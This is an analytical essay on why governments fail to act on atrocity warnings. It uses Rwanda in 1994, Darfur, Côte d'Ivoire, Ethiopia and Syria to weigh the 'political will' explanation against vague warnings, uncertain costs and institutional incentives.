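# Does a lack of political will explain the failure to act on atrocity warnings?

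## What an atrocity warning is and how it can fail to bring action

An atrocity warning is a message to people able to act that mass killing or comparable crimes against civilians are likely in a named place. The sender may be a peacekeeping commander, a diplomat, an intelligence analyst or a human rights group, and the recipient is usually a government or a UN body. More than 130 states have joined the 1948 Genocide Convention, which obliges them to prevent genocide and defines it by the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. In 2005 UN member states endorsed a wider principle, the Responsibility to Protect (R2P). It requires each state to protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states to help or step in. "Atrocity" covers all four, so the sender of a warning need not settle whether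 the expected killing will meet the legal test of genocide.

Governments have often received atrocity warnings and done little. The usual explanation, which Samantha Power made famous in her 2002 history of American responses to genocide, is that leaders lacked political will because they were unwilling to make the sacrifices that acting required. Critics reply that this only restates the failure. They blame vague warnings, uncertainty about what intervening would require and achieve, and institutions that avoid risk. The dispute is now also relevant to AI, because some researchers warn that AI progress may accelerate sharply once AI systems do AI research, and governments must decide how to respond.

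### Rwanda, 1993 to 1994

Most of the argument draws on one case, Rwanda. In August 1993 its government signed a peace agreement at Arusha, in Tanzania, with the Rwandese Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel movement. The UN sent a force called UNAMIR, under the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, to help carry out the agreement. The fullest record of what followed is the report of an independent inquiry that the United Nations (1999) commissioned from Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, and two colleagues.

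| Date | Event | UN military personnel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1993 | The Security Council creates UNAMIR | 2,548 authorised |
| 11 January 1994 | Dallaire cables New York about an informant's account of plans to kill Tutsi; UN Headquarters forbids him to raid an arms cache | |
| 6 April | Attackers shoot down President Habyarimana's plane; the killing begins within hours | about 2,500 present |
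| 7 April | Rwandan soldiers kill the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers | |
| 21 April | The Security Council votes unanimously to cut the force | 1,570 present, about 270 authorised |
| Early May | | 444 present |
| 17 May | The Security Council votes to reinforce the force | 5,500 authorised |
| 18 July | The RPF controls the country outside a French-run zone and declares a ceasefire; about 800,000 people have died in some 100 days | |
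| 25 July | | 550 present |

Authorised and actual strength differ a good deal, and retellings often mix them up. The opening figure of 2,548, which UN Peacekeeping breaks down into 2,217 formed troops and 331 military observers, is the authorised strength. *UN Council considering cutting Rwanda* (1994), a Reuters dispatch, reports that by the day of the April vote Belgium had pulled out its 430 peacekeepers and UN officials counted 1,570 military personnel still in the country. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 912* (1994) gave those who stayed the job of seeking a ceasefire, helping relief work resume and reporting on events. *UN Peacekeeping Force*, an entry in the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix database, puts the force at 444 people in early May, so on these figures it never shrank to 270. UNAMIR grew little after the Council voted to reinforce it, and ten weeks after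 that vote it had a tenth of the troops authorised.

Every explanation of the failure has to account for the January cable. Dallaire's informant trained men for the Interahamwe, the militia of the president's party. He said he had orders to register all Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected that the purpose was extermination. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes, and that the militia planned to provoke and kill Belgian soldiers so that Belgium would withdraw. He offered to show UNAMIR a cache of at least 135 weapons in return for protection for his family. Dallaire told UN headquarters that he meant to act within 36 hours, but that he had some doubts about the informant and could not rule out a trap.

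Other warnings came before and after. In August 1993 the UN published a report by Waly Bacre Ndiaye, its investigator of unlawful executions. He found that attackers were singling out Tutsi solely because of their ethnicity, and he discussed whether the word genocide applied. The officers planning UNAMIR that month apparently did not know about the report. On 23 February 1994 Dallaire wrote about death squad target lists and weapons distribution, and warned that "any spark on the security side could have catastrophic consequences".

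Read together, these messages seem to show the genocide approaching. That impression is partly hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable after it has happened. In *Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities*, a United States Institute of Peace paper, Woocher (2007) cautions that past genocides seem over-determined in retrospect, and the warnings plentiful and precise. People remember the cable because the genocide followed. But hindsight can't account for the whole impression, because the informant described the scheme against the Belgians twelve weeks before soldiers killed ten of them and Belgium left.

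### The stages a warning must pass

Woocher divides early warning into three tasks: periodically assessing risk across the world to produce a watch list, closely monitoring the countries on that list, and alerting decision makers early enough for them to prevent the killing rather than only limit it. Placing a country on a watch list is not in itself a warning, because it only identifies the country as being at higher risk than others over a period of years, and nobody may have told decision makers about that risk.

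Once someone sends a warning, people able to act on it must receive it, believe it, judge it actionable, and then act. The January cable fared differently at each stage.

Dallaire addressed the warning to the Secretary-General's military adviser, who shared it with the leaders of the UN's peacekeeping department, including its head, Kofi Annan. The two heads of the political department told the United Nations inquiry that they did not see it when it arrived. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said that nobody showed him a copy until later, although his office's archives held one. Nobody informed the Security Council, but on instructions from New York, UNAMIR's leaders briefed the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States in Kigali, who said they would consult their capitals. Two of the Council's five permanent members, France and the United States, therefore had a representative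 who knew the substance of the warning.

Annan's department replied that the information was cause for concern but contained inconsistencies, while Rwanda's prime minister designate, who had arranged the contact, declared total confidence in the informant. *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* (Woocher 2008) gives a general reason why senders and recipients disagree about warnings. People judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it. An analyst who spends weeks constructing a detailed massacre scenario therefore tends to overestimate its likelihood, while a minister who can't picture it at all may treat it as next to impossible. Woocher suggests that forecasters may also have used earlier massacres in Rwanda, with deaths in the thousands, as an anchor and adjusted too little from that starting figure.

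An actionable warning is specific enough about place, time, perpetrators and likelihood for a decision-maker to choose a response. The cable's warning about the arms cache was highly specific. It identified a city, a militia and a guide willing to lead the way, and the Secretary-General's representative in Kigali added that the informant had to hand out the weapons within 24 to 48 hours. The cable's warning of extermination was less actionable because it rested on one man's suspicion and gave no date.

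The warning led to some action. Headquarters ruled that a raid exceeded UNAMIR's mandate and told its leaders to confront President Habyarimana instead. He denied knowledge and promised to investigate, but UNAMIR never heard from him about any steps taken. The head of Habyarimana's party seemed unnerved, according to the Secretary-General's representative, and reportedly ordered the militia's weapons distributed faster. Officials took the warning seriously enough to reply the same day but chose a weak response that may have made things worse, so it is not quite accurate to say that the UN ignored it. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that the outcomes of warnings in general lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. On that spectrum, the cable belongs somewhere in the middle.

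### The warning-response gap and six reasons for it

The warning-response gap is the delay between a warning and preventive action, or the lack of any link between them. In Rwanda, 85 days passed between the warning cable and the first night of killing. Woocher called the gap the accepted central problem in preventing conflict, and it has persisted despite considerable investment in forecasting. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* repeats the complaint that even robust warning systems rarely lead to timely political action.

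The standard analysis, *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997), gives six reasons why policymakers stay passive after a warning.

An atrocity warning can fail at the start because leaders who see no important interest of their own in a distant country have little reason to study a warning about it. In 1993 Dallaire's reconnaissance team estimated that the Rwanda mission needed 4,500 troops. The United States suggested a symbolic presence of 100, and France thought 1,000 would be enough.

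The evidence is also usually ambiguous. An assassination or an arms shipment could be a sign of a coming massacre or war, or part of the ordinary violence of a bad year. After two Rwandan party leaders were murdered in late February 1994, UNAMIR reported that it had no compelling evidence of an ethnic motive. On 2 March, even Dallaire, who had written the January cable, discounted an ethnic motive in a meeting with ambassadors.

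Officials could sort such signs better with a sound theory of how political violence turns into mass killing, and George and Holl count the weakness of existing theory as a separate reason for failure. A decade later, Woocher found only partial improvement. Researchers could identify countries at elevated risk over several years but were much less able to say when killing would start. Of 39 genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) between 1955 and 2002, 18 began less than a year after the surrounding war or regime collapse began. In Burundi in 1988, civil violence and genocide began in the same month, so an annual watch list limited to countries already in conflict would have missed that case.

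Fear of false alarms also discourages people from giving warnings. An official who warns of a massacre that doesn't happen will find it harder to get others to listen next time. Successful prevention makes this worse, because to outsiders, a massacre that someone prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen.

Warnings can also fail for a more mundane reason: officials are overloaded. The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, whom Woocher quotes, observed that international officials already have more information than they can handle and mainly need ways to filter it. When Rwandan delegates came to New York in September 1993 to ask for a force quickly, Boutros-Ghali told them about the demands on the UN in Somalia and Bosnia and about its financial crisis. Even the UN office that Annan later set up to give early warning of genocide had only two full-time professional staff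 when Woocher wrote.

The last reason is fear of a slippery slope, where a modest first step may commit a government to larger ones that it would never have chosen at the outset. Somalia, where a relief operation had turned into urban combat in 1993, was the example people had in mind. Before the vote of 21 April 1994, Britain's delegation argued against reinforcing UNAMIR, saying Somalia had shown how quickly and dangerously conditions could change. George and Holl use the phrase "political will" only under this heading, and in quotation marks.

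So the scholars most closely associated with the gap between warning and action did not treat missing will as its general cause. Ambiguous signs, weak theory, false alarms and overload would hamper even a leader who cared a great deal about the victims. But these scholars list six mechanisms without measuring how much each contributes. Someone who blames a lack of political will can accept all six and still argue that low stakes were the main cause of inaction.

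### A decision rule for comparing the explanations

Risk, in the usual definition that Woocher adopts, is probability multiplied by consequences. To get from a risk to a decision one also needs to know what acting would achieve and what it would cost. A simple rule puts these together. Act if

p × e × H > C

where p is the probability of atrocity, e the share of the harm that acting would avert, H the weight that the decider gives to that harm, and C the cost of acting, in the same units as H. Rearranged, the rule gives a decision threshold, the probability above which acting is worth its cost to the person deciding: p must exceed C ÷ (e × H).

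If acting has a cost of 10, the harm is 100, and acting would avert a quarter of that harm (e = 0.25), the threshold is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. If acting would avert half (e = 0.5), the threshold falls to 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. A 30% risk therefore justifies action only in the second case, even though the warning and the decider's concern for the victims are the same in both. A low-cost measure can also have a high threshold if it averts little harm. A diplomatic protest with a cost of 1 that averts 5% of the harm has a threshold of 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, the same as the action that has a cost of 10 and averts half.

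A threshold of 20% also implies many false alarms. Someone who rightly acts on every warning at exactly that level will be acting where no atrocity was coming in four cases out of five.

Real forecasts fall in the range where a decider's threshold for acting matters. Barbara Harff, a political scientist, built the leading statistical model of genocide risk from 126 cases of internal war or regime collapse since 1955. Of these, 35 led to genocide or politicide, which gives a base rate (the frequency across similar cases, before considering anything particular to one of them) of 28%. Woocher recalculated her results and found that mass killing followed in 26 of the 51 cases the model classed as dangerous, or 51%, and in 9 of the 75 it classed as safe, or 12%. A decider with a threshold of 40% would not act on the base rate alone but would act on a "dangerous" classification. With a threshold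 of 20%, the base rate is already enough to justify acting, and the model is useful mainly for ruling countries out. The 51% probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Harff fitted the model to the same cases, and Woocher found no test on new ones in her major publications.

The rule is useful because the rival explanations of inaction concern different terms in it, but it does not describe how leaders think. Psychological research, as Woocher summarises it, suggests that policymakers will often risk a greater loss later rather than accept a certain one now, which would keep some of them from acting even above their own threshold. Leaders also have several possible measures to choose from, each with its own e and C, and they can wait for more information.

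If warnings were too vague, decision-makers could not tell whether the probability of an atrocity (p) was 5% or 50%, and so could not tell whether it passed the threshold for acting. If the effects (e) and costs (C) of intervening were unclear, they might have known that p was high but still had to guess at e and C. According to the political will explanation, leaders had adequate estimates of all three but gave too little weight to the lives of distant foreigners (H).

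The institutional explanation raises the prior question of whose costs and losses to count. Suppose that for a government as a whole C is 10, H is 100 and e is 0.5, so it should act when the probability of an atrocity is above 20%. The official who must approve the operation would take the blame if it went wrong, so he adds 20 to C, which raises his threshold to 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. He will turn down every warning between 20% and 60%, even though his government would do better to act and he may care about the victims as much as anyone.

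An observer who knows only that a government did not act can infer that p × e × H looked smaller than C to whoever decided, but not which term was responsible. Halving H raises the threshold exactly as much as halving e or doubling C. Concluding that H was low therefore requires separate evidence about H, and critics who call the political will explanation circular say that its proponents seldom supply any.

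## The case that leaders lacked political will

The most serious attempt to supply that separate evidence is the work on American policy by Samantha Power, who covered the war in Bosnia as a journalist and later became US ambassador to the UN. *Bystanders to Genocide* (Power, 2001), on Rwanda, draws on sixty interviews with officials in the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council. It also uses hundreds of pages of records that the National Security Archive, a nonprofit group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *A Problem from Hell* (Power, 2002) extends the inquiry to a century of genocides. By then Power had interviewed more than 300 Americans who had shaped policy or tried to.

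### What Power found in the US records

In Power's account, American officials led the effort to remove most of the peacekeepers already in Rwanda, worked to block reinforcements, and refused to jam the radio broadcasts that helped organise the killing. Staying out of Rwanda was an explicit aim of US policy. *Evidence of Inaction* (Ferroggiaro, 2001) reproduces sixteen of the documents behind this account. They show US diplomats lobbying in April 1994 for a total withdrawal of the UN force, which went further than the cut the Security Council voted for. Secretary of State Warren Christopher did not authorise officials to use the word "genocide" until 21 May, in the seventh week of the killing, and they waited another three weeks to use it in public. White House e-mails that the National Security Archive (2015) released also point to a decisive American role in the pullout.

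Democracy Now!'s *Refusing to Call It Genocide* quotes a declassified document that warns officials to be careful because a finding of genocide could commit the government "to actually 'do something.'" This is better evidence of motive than inaction alone, because the document dates from the time and treats an obligation to act as something to avoid. But it doesn't show whether the writer was indifferent to the Tutsi or feared another Somalia.

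Officials also knew much once the killing had begun. Within three days, American diplomats in Rwanda were reporting that well-armed extremists meant to eliminate the Tutsi. By the end of the second week, nongovernmental groups were urging the administration to use the word "genocide", and State Department lawyers soon began debating whether it applied. Yet for the first three weeks the most influential policymakers described the dead as casualties of a civil war, and they insist that they believed this. Power answers that they could have believed it only by ignoring the newspapers and their own government's reporting.

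All of this concerns a genocide already under way, and her evidence on the months of warning before it points less clearly to a lack of will. Tony Marley, the US military liaison to the Rwandan peace talks, respected Dallaire but thought him a well-meaning newcomer to Africa and doubted that he knew what he was talking about. Wesley Clark, then a senior planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, remembers staff officers asking after the plane crash whether it was "Hutu and Tutsi or Tutu and Hutsi". People who did not know the names of the two groups had not weighed a warning and rejected it. One can call this an indirect failure of will, since governments tend to learn about places they care about, but it is quite different from deciding to let people die.

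American reluctance had also shaped the mission before anyone on it sent a warning. By Power's account, Dallaire wanted 5,000 troops (the UN inquiry gives 4,500) but cut his request to 2,500 after his superiors told him that the United States would never agree to pay for so many. At the time, Congress owed the UN half a billion dollars. Dallaire reduced his request because his superiors expected the United States to refuse, so Washington didn't have to.

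### Why no president paid for inaction

Power rejects three familiar explanations of American passivity: that the government did not know, that it knew but did not care, and that it could have done nothing useful. She concludes that American leaders "did not act because they did not want to", a line Amstutz quotes in his review of the book. Her explanation differs from the second because she holds that leaders believed genocide was wrong, but would not spend the military, financial, diplomatic or domestic political capital needed to stop it.

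It is hard to believe that the officials involved were simply callous. Power told PBS that they were precisely the people one would have wanted in those jobs. Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, had resigned from government in 1970 and then co-written an essay attacking a foreign policy culture in which talk of human suffering counted as weakness. Looking back on Rwanda, he called his own part "truly pathetic", according to a Hoover Institution review of Power's book.

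Samantha Power argues that officials did so little because of domestic politics. Officials, she told an audience at Princeton University, "see no costs to standing by, and enormous costs to standing up". Members of Congress, editorial writers, campaigners and voters mostly keep quiet, and leaders take their silence for indifference. No US president has made preventing genocide a priority, and none has suffered politically for neglecting it. Power had once called American policy on Bosnia a failure, but she came to think that the political system was working as designed, because leaders were doing what it rewarded.

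One more term brings this mechanism into the decision rule. Let B be the political price a leader pays if the atrocity happens and he has done nothing. He then acts if

p × (e × H + B) > C

Suppose a leader gives the harm a weight of only 20, and an action would avert half of it but has drawbacks he weighs at 10. If B, the penalty he faces for standing by, is zero, p would have to exceed 10 ÷ 10, or 100%, so he never acts. With a penalty of 15, the threshold falls to 10 ÷ 25, or 40%, although he cares about the victims no more than before. This is why Power puts her hope in public pressure more than in better leaders. But public pressure can also produce action that does almost nothing for the victims. If the action would avert only 5% of the harm, the threshold is 10 ÷ 16, or about 63%, and above it he will act mainly to escape blame.

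Her main evidence for the mechanism is that presidents from Nixon to Clinton, of both parties and with very different ideas about foreign policy, responded to genocide in much the same way. This is evidence against explanations that rely on one president's character or the confusion of one crisis. But if no president ever suffered politically for inaction, these cases give little basis for judging whether political consequences would have changed the response.

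Bosnia comes closest to showing that leaders lacked political will. American television news covered the Serb campaign nightly for three years, and US policy barely changed. Power writes that it changed once Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, had persuaded Congress to lift the arms embargo on Bosnia. Information had been plentiful all along, but political pressure was one new element. Power adds that American military involvement had also come to feel unavoidable by then, and Serb forces took Srebrenica and massacred thousands of men and boys that same summer.

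In the case of Iraq, political pressure worked against action. Saddam Hussein's forces gassed and executed about 100,000 people in his 1987–88 campaign against the country's rural Kurds. Peter Galbraith, a Senate staff member, then drafted a bill to cut off American agricultural and manufacturing credits to Iraq. The White House, the State Department and the farm lobby defeated it. Nobody had proposed sending troops, so fear of casualties cannot explain the outcome.

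Power also answers the claim that officials honestly doubted intervention would work. She found that in case after case they made the same arguments, that action would be futile, would hurt the people it was meant to help, or would endanger some other important goal. In her reading, officials talked themselves into these beliefs so that they could oppose genocide in general without supporting action against it in any particular case. If she is right, a leader's low estimate of e may be a result of unwillingness and not a rival explanation of inaction. But an honest pessimist would have made the same arguments. To tell the two apart, one would want to know whether officials asked for an assessment of the options before calling them hopeless, and whether they were as sceptical of interventions they favoured.

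### What changed when UN warnings improved

If poor warnings had caused the failures, better warnings should have reduced them. McLoughlin, Gifkins and Bellamy (2023) come close to testing this in *The Evolution of Mass Atrocity Early Warning in the UN Secretariat*. They divide early warning into gathering information, analysing it and communicating it to decision makers, and trace how the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, did each in four crises, one from each decade since the 1990s.

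| Crisis | Information | Analysis of atrocity risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | Plentiful, from Dallaire | None | UN officials keep the January cable from the Security Council |
| Darfur, 2003–04 | Scarce for the first six months | UN departments disagree | Long delay |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–11 | Plentiful, from peacekeepers and NGOs | Genocide framework of 2009 | 2,000 more troops and a stronger mandate |
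| Ethiopia, 2020–21 | Plentiful, from UN human rights staff and others | Framework of 2014 for all atrocity crimes | Informal discussion and a press statement |

In 1994 the Secretariat had no procedure for assessing the risk of genocide. At least one official improvised by putting Dallaire's cable in a special black folder to mark it as more serious than the rest. Staff decided what to do based on the mission's mandate and the need to preserve the peace agreement, and McLoughlin and colleagues think this made the warning easier to set aside.

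Progress afterwards was slow. A 2006 audit found that the political department's desk officers had about ninety minutes a day for monitoring. Most covered five countries each, which left about eighteen minutes a day per country. The Secretary-General asked for 96 more posts, and member states approved 49. But the UN did appoint a special adviser on genocide in 2004, and his office produced an eight-point framework for assessing genocide risk in 2009. A second adviser, on the responsibility to protect (R2P), joined him, and a framework covering all four atrocity crimes followed in 2014.

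An early test came in Côte d'Ivoire, where President Laurent Gbagbo lost an election in late 2010 and refused to leave office. Forces on both sides began attacking civilians, and UN peacekeepers already in the country could report what they saw. On 29 December the two advisers issued a public warning that followed the framework closely, citing incitement by political leaders, the country's history of internal conflict, and reports that opponents' homes had been marked by ethnicity. In January the Secretary-General used similar terms to ask the Security Council for 2,000 more troops, and the Council agreed that month. On 30 March, after pressure from the African Union and the West African regional bloc, the Council authorised the peacekeepers to use all necessary means to protect civilians.

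McLoughlin and colleagues credit the framework and the advisers' direct access to the Secretary-General with part of this success. In Ethiopia, they argue, the UN had even better tools but achieved almost nothing. The UN human rights office had been voicing concern since 2018. War between the government and the rulers of the northern region of Tigray broke out on 3 November 2020, and on 12 November the advisers warned of a heightened risk of genocide and other atrocities. Security Council members discussed the war under "any other business" and issued a press statement in April 2021, but never put the war on the Council's formal agenda. The study concludes that recent failures come from a lack of political will, and no longer from a lack of warning.

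The four cases show that a good warning isn't enough, but they are weaker support for the claim about will. For Ethiopia, McLoughlin and colleagues present no interviews with Council members and no records of what governments wanted, so they infer unwillingness from how little followed the warning. The crises in Côte d'Ivoire and Ethiopia also differed in other ways. Côte d'Ivoire already had a peacekeeping force that the Council could enlarge, and African organisations were asking for action. Ethiopia had no such force, and its government campaigned against foreign interference and later expelled seven senior UN officials. Acting there would have been harder and might have achieved less. The advisers' statement on Ethiopia also came nine days after the fighting started, which is late for an early warning. McLoughlin and colleagues call for more research on how warning and response are connected.

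Their best evidence of unwillingness comes from Darfur, although they partly blame poor warning for the failure there. When Mukesh Kapila, the senior UN humanitarian official in Sudan, tried to alert member states six months into the conflict, he found that they already had extensive intelligence about destroyed villages. They repeatedly told him "not to rock the boat" because they were trying to finish a peace agreement between northern and southern Sudan. The Ethiopian case lacks a stated reason like this for doing nothing. Meanwhile, the UN's political department was describing the violence in Darfur as routine and tribal, and the United States and Britain adopted that description.

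### Permanent members with reasons to say no

The study of the Secretariat does not explain why states would reject a good warning. In *The Viability of the "Responsibility to Prevent"*, Hehir (2015) looks for the explanation in the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto enforcement. He argues that these members sometimes support the perpetrator and sometimes ignore the victims because they have no national interest in helping them. R2P did not change the members' powers or interests.

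Hehir's central comparison, between Libya and Syria in 2011, is hard to reconcile with the view that bad warnings explain inaction. None of the world's risk assessments had flagged Libya as a likely site of mass atrocities, and CrisisWatch, the International Crisis Group's monitoring bulletin, did not mention the country that February. Yet the Security Council passed its first resolution on 26 February, about ten days after the situation began to deteriorate sharply, and authorised a no-fly zone on 17 March. On Syria, by contrast, Russia and China had used their veto four times by May 2014, the last time to block a referral to the International Criminal Court. Hehir attributes the difference to Russia's support for Bashar al-Assad at a time when Muammar Gaddafi had no powerful allies left.

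Hehir suggests that a likely veto also makes atrocities more probable, because a leader who expects protection has less to fear from committing them. He offers no direct evidence of Assad's thinking, but reasonably assumes that Assad could foresee a veto. If that assumption holds, the positions of outside powers affect the probability of atrocities as well as the response to them.

Jed Lea-Henry, another writer on R2P, similarly argues that sovereignty, the usual official reason for staying out of another country's affairs, was never the real barrier. Libya partly supports this. The Council authorised force against a sitting government within weeks once no permanent member wanted to protect it. But sovereignty did matter earlier in the process. McLoughlin and colleagues attribute decades of resistance to UN early warning to member states' fear that the UN might one day use it against them.

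### The inference by elimination

Power, McLoughlin and colleagues, Hehir and Lea-Henry rely on different evidence, but their arguments share a form:

1. Leaders were warned.
2. They could have acted.
3. They did not act.
4. So they were unwilling.

McCarthy reports Power's conclusion that the United States failed to act because it lacked will, not because it lacked knowledge or influence. Hardly anyone disputes that leaders failed to act, at least on the scale required. Whether they were warned depends on the date. Power's case is strong for late April 1994 but much weaker for January, when the Americans who heard Dallaire's fears tended to doubt him. The first finding her book lists is that, before a genocide, policymakers assume nobody would be irrational enough to commit one. *An End to Evasion* (2002), Harvard Magazine's review of the book, takes its first lesson to be that Americans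 lacked imagination, not information. Woocher described the same failure to picture a massacre, which lowers a leader's estimate of p however willing he is to act.

The argument depends largely on the claim that leaders "could have acted", which can mean either that they had some useful step open to them or that they could have prevented most of the killing with risks and losses they might reasonably have accepted. The first claim is easy to defend for Rwanda, since the United States could have refrained from lobbying to remove peacekeepers whom other countries had supplied. But it supports only the conclusion that officials were unwilling to take that particular step. The conclusion that 800,000 people died because leaders lacked will requires the second claim, and Power's records of American deliberations cannot establish what an intervention would have achieved.

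Power treats the US refusal to jam radio broadcasts during the Rwandan genocide as a plain case of unwillingness, since jamming would have put few Americans at risk. The political scientist Scott Straus later interviewed more than 200 convicted perpetrators. Most of them knew the broadcasts, but they said they had joined in because men with authority recruited them face to face and they feared the consequences of refusing. The Nation reports that jamming might have delayed the violence without changing the outcome, so the measure may have had little chance of preventing the genocide. This does not excuse the officials who refused it. They could not have known what Straus would find, and according to Ferroggiaro's documents, they objected to the cost and worried about international law. Their refusal is good evidence of their priorities, but it does little to explain why the genocide succeeded.

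Elimination also works only if there are no explanations besides ignorance, impotence and a leader's unwillingness. Ferroggiaro found that bureaucratic infighting slowed the American response, and infighting may cause an organisation to fail in ways that no one in it chose.

### Indifference, opposed interests and fear of voters

Even when it is correct to infer that leaders were unwilling to act, their reasons can differ. An indifferent leader cares little or not at all about the victims. A leader with opposed interests has something to lose if the perpetrator is stopped, such as an ally, a market or a peace agreement. A leader who fears voters may want to act but expects them to punish a costly intervention and forgive a failure to stop a distant massacre.

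If leaders were indifferent, they should have refused even measures that asked very little of them, and they should have responded in much the same way from one crisis to the next. The long record of American passivity that Power documents fits this, as does her remark at Princeton that the victims' lives do not weigh heavily in the political calculation. Indifference describes individuals less well, since Lake, for one, was not indifferent. At a Carnegie Council (2002) event with Power, the political scientist Michael Barnett, who worked at the US mission to the UN during the genocide, recalled officials who had come to see leaving Dallaire without reinforcements as the moral choice.

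Opposed interests explain the failure to act in Syria, where Russia was protecting an ally, as well as the farm credits to Iraq and the pressure on Kapila over Darfur. They explain little about the failure in Rwanda, at least on the American side, because the United States had no stake in the success of the men organising the killing.

Fear of voters is the sense of "lacking political will" that best fits Clinton in 1994. Dallaire sent his cable three months after 18 American soldiers died in a single battle in Somalia, as Power recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *Remember the Blood Frenzy of Rwanda*, and almost nobody in the United States was demanding action in Rwanda. Fear of voters is also the sense most open to change, because campaigners can make inaction politically riskier for an American president, as Dole did over Bosnia. They have much less influence over a Russian government that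 wants the perpetrator to win, so Hehir, unlike Power, looks for a remedy in how the Security Council makes decisions.

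## The objection that political will is a circular explanation

People use "a lack of political will" to describe different reasons for doing nothing, including indifference, opposed interests and fear of voters. Critics object that the phrase doesn't explain any failure to act, because it fits all of them. In 1998 Linn Hammergren, writing on legal reform for the US Agency for International Development, complained that political will is "never defined except by its absence". *Understanding Change as Politics not Political Will*, a British government note for people working in development aid, takes up her remark. The complaint combines three charges, and any one of them can apply to an explanation without the others.

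The charge of circular definition is that people use "political will" to mean whatever produces action. In that case, "they did not act because they lacked the will" is true by definition. Even careful definitions can have this problem. *Understanding 'Political Will'*, a paper on development policy, rejects the usual vague usage and defines the term narrowly as a politician's determination "to do and say things that will produce a desired outcome". Read literally, this denies political will to a leader who tries hard and fails, because nothing he did produced the outcome.

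Under the charge of circular evidence, political will may be real and separate from action, but the only evidence anyone offers for its absence is that nobody acted. This is circular explanation in the strict sense, where the only evidence for an explanation is the thing it is meant to explain. Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, observe that people have usually treated a failed reform as proof that will was missing and a successful one as proof that it was there. Claims about genocide are often just as general. Stanton, in a 2024 essay, *Looking Backward into The Future*, attributes the failure to prevent genocide to a lack of political will. A claim about so many cases would need evidence of what leaders wanted in each.

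The charge of shallowness is that the explanation helps no one even if it is true. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, co-chaired the commission that developed R2P. In *From Ideas to Action*, Evans (2010) says that to blame a lack of political will "is simply to restate the problem", and that it provides neither an explanation nor a strategy for change. The first half of this sounds like a complaint about circularity, but the rest of his speech is about strategy. He does not doubt that will exists or that it was missing. He thinks people have to build it "case by case, context by context", and he tells campaigners to organise instead of complaining. He also warns that there can be too much political will, citing the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he could not say if he thought it was merely another name for action.

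### Two governments and one warning

Suppose two governments receive the same warning of a 30% chance of a massacre. Government A acts and government B does not. An observer remarks that A had the political will and B lacked it. If his only evidence is what they did, he has not explained why they acted differently. He could not have been wrong, because he would have said the opposite if B had acted and A had not.

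He has also lumped together several possible reasons. Say that for A the action has a cost of 10 and would avert half the harm, to which A gives a weight of 100. Then p × e × H is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, or 15, and A acts. B could have reached the opposite decision in several ways:

| How B differs from A | p × e × H | C | Would B act on a plan that averts 75% of the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives the victims less weight (H = 40) | 6 | 10 | No (9 against 10) |
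| It expects less from acting (e = 0.2) | 6 | 10 | Yes (22.5 against 10) |
| Acting costs it more (C = 20) | 15 | 20 | Yes (22.5 against 20) |

B's inaction looks the same in each row. But if a planner found a better option and convinced B that it would work, B would act in the second and third rows but not in the first. If the only evidence that B lacked will is that it did nothing, the planner can't use that explanation to judge whether the effort is worthwhile.

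Now suppose a researcher rates how much governments A and B each cared about the victims, without knowing that A acted and B did not. She uses only cabinet minutes, budget requests and instructions to ambassadors written before the decisions. If she rates A high and B low, the political will explanation gains some support. If she rates both high, something other than a lack of concern stopped B. If she rates both low, A must have had another reason to act, such as refugees at its border. If she rates B higher than A, the explanation is wrong about this pair. Even the favourable result would not settle much, because two governments differ in too many other ways, but this test could show the explanation to be wrong.

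She would need to choose her documents carefully. If an official wrote "we will not intervene" in a memo the day before the formal decision, the memo would predict the outcome but explain very little of it, because it records the same decision. Papers written before anyone had settled on a course are better evidence, especially if they show what officials were prepared to give up. Even these can mislead, because an official who cares about the victims may write only about national interests if he thinks that will persuade his minister.

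Some research on real cases comes fairly close to this. According to the Belfer Center's *Courage First*, Amanda Rothschild studied American responses to mass killing using material from eight archives and oral history interviews. In *Rousing a Response*, she finds that presidents strengthen their response when members of their inner circle dissent, when Congress applies pressure, and when they face political harm themselves. Her example is the War Refugee Board, which the United States created in 1944 and which she credits with saving 200,000 Jews. Historians can establish from dated papers whether advisers dissented and whether Congress applied pressure. The threat of political harm is harder to establish, because historians may be tempted to assume that a president who changed course must have felt threatened.

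*Mobilizing the Will to Intervene* (2010) draws on interviews with eighty people involved in the American and Canadian responses to Rwanda in 1994 and Kosovo in 1999. Interviews years later are weaker evidence than documents from the time, because people know how things turned out and have reputations to protect. But the book usefully distinguishes an absence of will to intervene from "the presence of the will not to intervene", which struck its writers more. A will not to intervene can leave many traces, such as the American lobbying against the UN force in Rwanda, while an absence of will leaves few.

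### A definition in four parts

Post and her co-authors tried to define political will so that researchers could measure it. Their full definition has four components, and its short version is the extent of committed support among key decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. They leave action out because they take "will" to mean an intention. They also treat political will as belonging to a group, so one politician's wish does not count unless he is a dictator who can impose it.

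The first component is enough decision makers to get the policy approved and carried out. A UN force needs votes from nine of the Security Council's fifteen members, no veto from a permanent member, and governments willing to send troops. An analyst can use the rules to list these decision makers before anyone votes. This definition may differ greatly from what people normally mean by political will, though. Under it, the Council lacked political will on Syria because Russia and China blocked action, however much the other members wanted to act.

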